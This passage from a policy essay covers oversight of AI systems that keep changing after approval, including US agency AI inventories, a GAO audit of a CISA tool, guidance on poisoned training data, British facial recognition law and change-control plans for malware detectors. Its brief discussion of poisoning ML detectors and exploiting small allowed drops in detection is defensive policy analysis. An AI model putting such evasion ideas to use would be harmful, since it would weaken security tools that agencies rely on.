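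The FBI gave even less detail. It listed nine high-impact uses, and an outside analysis found that none had yet completed the steps required by the April deadline, according to Biometric Update's *FBI’s AI, biometrics boom is accelerating, but paperwork isn’t keeping up*. All but one appeared to run on vendors' software, and the FBI often didn't name the product. This second-hand account predates the deadline, so it doesn't show whether the FBI complied in time.

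### GAO's audit of a tool that learns

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examined entries of this kind. DHS's first list, in 2022, contained 21 uses of AI, two of them for cybersecurity. One scored incoming threat reports. The other, CISA's tool for finding personal data in those reports, learns from staff feedback.

In July 2023, CISA staff told the auditors that the scoring tool had not been built as AI. DHS's technology office replied that the tool met the broad legal definition of AI, and it was still on the list that November. The office had reviewed 79 proposed entries but relied on DHS's component agencies to say whether each was AI. CISA still states in its undated public list that machine learning helps score the reports. Unless CISA has rebuilt the tool since the audit, at least one of these descriptions is wrong.

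The sample is small, but the error is basic. If an agency isn't sure whether a tool uses machine learning, nobody can rely on its list to find out which tools keep learning.

GAO then checked the personal-data tool against 11 practices for managing AI. CISA fully followed four of them and partly followed five. It did not follow the two that matter most for poisoning, which were documenting where the tool's data came from and assessing whether the data were reliable.

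GAO later closed all eight of its recommendations, satisfied that CISA had fixed the problems. Analysts now get a monthly display that includes the rate of false detections, and privacy staff review the tool twice a year. CISA also tests whether the tool recognises sample names and numbers in various formats. This test can reveal personal data that the tool misses, which the analysts' daily feedback mostly can't. The document on data sources describes how reports arrive from outside partners. GAO does not mention any check for partners who send deliberately misleading reports.

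The audit took about 17 months, from September 2022 to February 2024. A vendor that retrained its model monthly would have released about 17 versions in that time. An audit of such a product has to examine the process that produces the versions, because findings about any single version would be out of date before publication.

### Advice on poisoned data

Vassilev and colleagues' 2025 attack taxonomy for NIST is voluntary and gives buyers and suppliers common names for poisoning and backdoors. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain issued voluntary guidance on AI data security. It advises organisations to record where their data come from, verify data before training, authenticate changes with digital signatures and monitor for drift.

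This is good advice, but a digital signature only shows who approved a file and that nobody has altered it since. If a registered contributor submits a poisoned file, the signature will still be valid. Signatures are more useful after an attack, when the vendor needs to find everything that contributor sent.

CISA's *Partner AI Publications* also lists guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre for organisations that want to buy a ready-made security tool with AI at its core. That describes an agency choosing a malware detector more closely than most of the binding rules do. The agency could make such guidance binding on a supplier by writing it into the contract.

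### British law

Britain has no law specifically about facial recognition. Police rely on their common-law powers and must comply with data protection, human rights and equality law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, in a case brought by a Cardiff resident, Edward Bridges. The judges found that officers had too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. They also found that the force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex.

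The supplier had refused to disclose details of its training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The court thought this might be understandable, but ruled that the police still had their own duty to check for bias. The ruling is a strong precedent for other agencies that buy such software. The equality duty also lasts as long as the police use the software, so a new algorithm or a lower threshold should prompt another check.

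The specific law and independent watchdog that the Home Office announced in November 2026 are still proposals. If the watchdog only approves new systems, it will have the same problem as other regulators with systems that change after approval. It would also need to be told when a system's algorithm, threshold or watchlist policy changes.

Malware detectors mostly classify files, not people, so none of this applies to them in the same way. The table summarises which rules apply in late 2026.

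| Rules | Malware detectors | Facial recognition | Binding now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules | Mostly outside | Police searches and some border uses | No, from December 2027 |
| M-25-21 | Only if the agency decides they are high-impact | Presumed high-impact in law enforcement | Yes, for most federal agencies |
| NIST taxonomy and joint guidance | Relevant | Relevant | No |
| British data protection, equality and human rights law | Mainly where files contain personal data | Yes | Yes |

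### Approving future changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a method for medical devices that could help. Since December 2022 the law has allowed it to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. A company that makes software for reading scans, for example, may want to retrain it as hospitals supply more images. Its plan has three parts:

1. A description of each change the company intends to make.
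2. A protocol that sets out what data it will use, how it will retrain and test the software, what results count as a pass and how it will release the update.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes.

If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make the changes it describes without a new application. This exemption does not cover changes that fall outside the plan or fail its tests. The EU's exception for pre-determined changes is similar, but the provider often carries out the conformity assessment itself, whereas the FDA reviews the plan.

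### A plan for malware detection

No regulator could approve a malware detector's updates one by one, because a product that updates every hour has 8,760 updates a year. Delaying updates for review is also risky. At the daily rate AV-TEST reports, more than three million new malware samples would appear during a one-week review, although the old version would catch many of them.

A plan could work better, because the regulator would approve the tests instead of each update. But if the plan lets each weekly version catch up to 0.1 percentage points less malware than the one before, every version could pass and the detector could still be catching 5.2 points less after a year. A patient attacker could exploit this. The plan should therefore also compare each new version with the one the regulator originally approved, using both old malware and a regularly updated collection of new malware.

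The tests would also have to be large. If a detector raises no false alarms on *n* harmless files, the tester can be about 95% confident that its true rate of false alarms is below 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below ten in a million, the vendor would need to test 300,000 harmless files without a false alarm. A computer can check that many files quickly, but the vendor has to keep the collection up to date.

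The plan would have to cover lists and detection rules as well as models. A plan that covered only retraining would not have covered CrowdStrike's faulty update of 2024. For urgent threats, the regulator could allow a shorter set of tests as long as the update still went to a small group of machines first.

Publishing the plan in full is riskier for a malware detector than for a medical device that detects tumours, because attackers could use the exact tests, thresholds and data sources to change their malware so that it gets past the detector. The vendor could give those details to the regulator in confidence and publish the test results, the date of each release and the faults it found.

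### A plan for facial recognition

Change control plans suit facial recognition better in some ways, because the network changes much less often. A plan could require the agency, before using a new network, to test it on photographs from the agency's own cameras and choose a new threshold. It could also require another test whenever the gallery doubled. These requirements would be easy to check, and the agency would have fewer reasons to keep them secret.

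But a plan agreed between a supplier and a regulator doesn't help someone the system has misidentified. That person needs to know that a face search took place and have a way to challenge the result. M-25-21 requires an appeal process, but its seven practices don't include telling people that an agency used AI on them, and people who don't know about a search are unlikely to appeal.

The two wrong names in the Oregon case show that the appeal also needs records. A version log would preserve the network, threshold and gallery used in each search. Without one, the agency might repeat the search months later with a newer network and a larger gallery, get a different answer and learn little about the original mistake.

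### Speed, secrecy and independent checks

Agencies and suppliers have good reasons to resist slow approvals and detailed disclosure. M-25-21 directs agencies to cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks". According to Biometric Update, the FBI told the Justice Department's inspector general that changing policies could create a backlog of AI systems waiting for approval. Malware developers and competitors could learn from a detailed description of how a detector works. The Justice Department also withholds some entries and details from its public list.

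But the FBI's evidence also supports the critics. The bureau complained that vendors may build AI into their products without giving buyers enough technical detail to check it. Those buyers can't tell whether a product has changed, let alone whether the change was safe. Critics of the FBI want it to publish what data a model learned from, what its error rates are in FBI work and how the bureau checks for drift.

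The need for secrecy is a strong reason not to publish a malware detector's thresholds or data sources, but a weak reason to withhold them from an auditor who must keep them confidential. The reviewer required by M-25-21 works for the agency being reviewed. GAO is independent of the agencies, and it corrected an official account that DHS's own review had left uncorrected.

A version log would be the easiest of the critics' proposals to adopt. For a malware detector, it could record the date of each release, the data added, the test results and who approved it. The vendor needs most of this information anyway to undo a poisoned update. Incident reports would harm suppliers' reputations more, so some suppliers would not publish them voluntarily. CrowdStrike published a detailed account of its 2024 failure, but that failure crashed millions of computers and would have been hard to hide. A vendor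 could much more easily conceal a poisoned model that missed one family of malware, even though other vendors might have trained on the same files.

One audit of a widely used EDR product could serve dozens of agencies, and the Executive Office of the President already tells agencies to reuse one another's assessments of AI performance. Reuse makes sense when the agencies run the same version with the same settings. For facial recognition, an agency that reused another's test results would also have to check that its cameras, threshold and gallery were similar enough for those results to apply.
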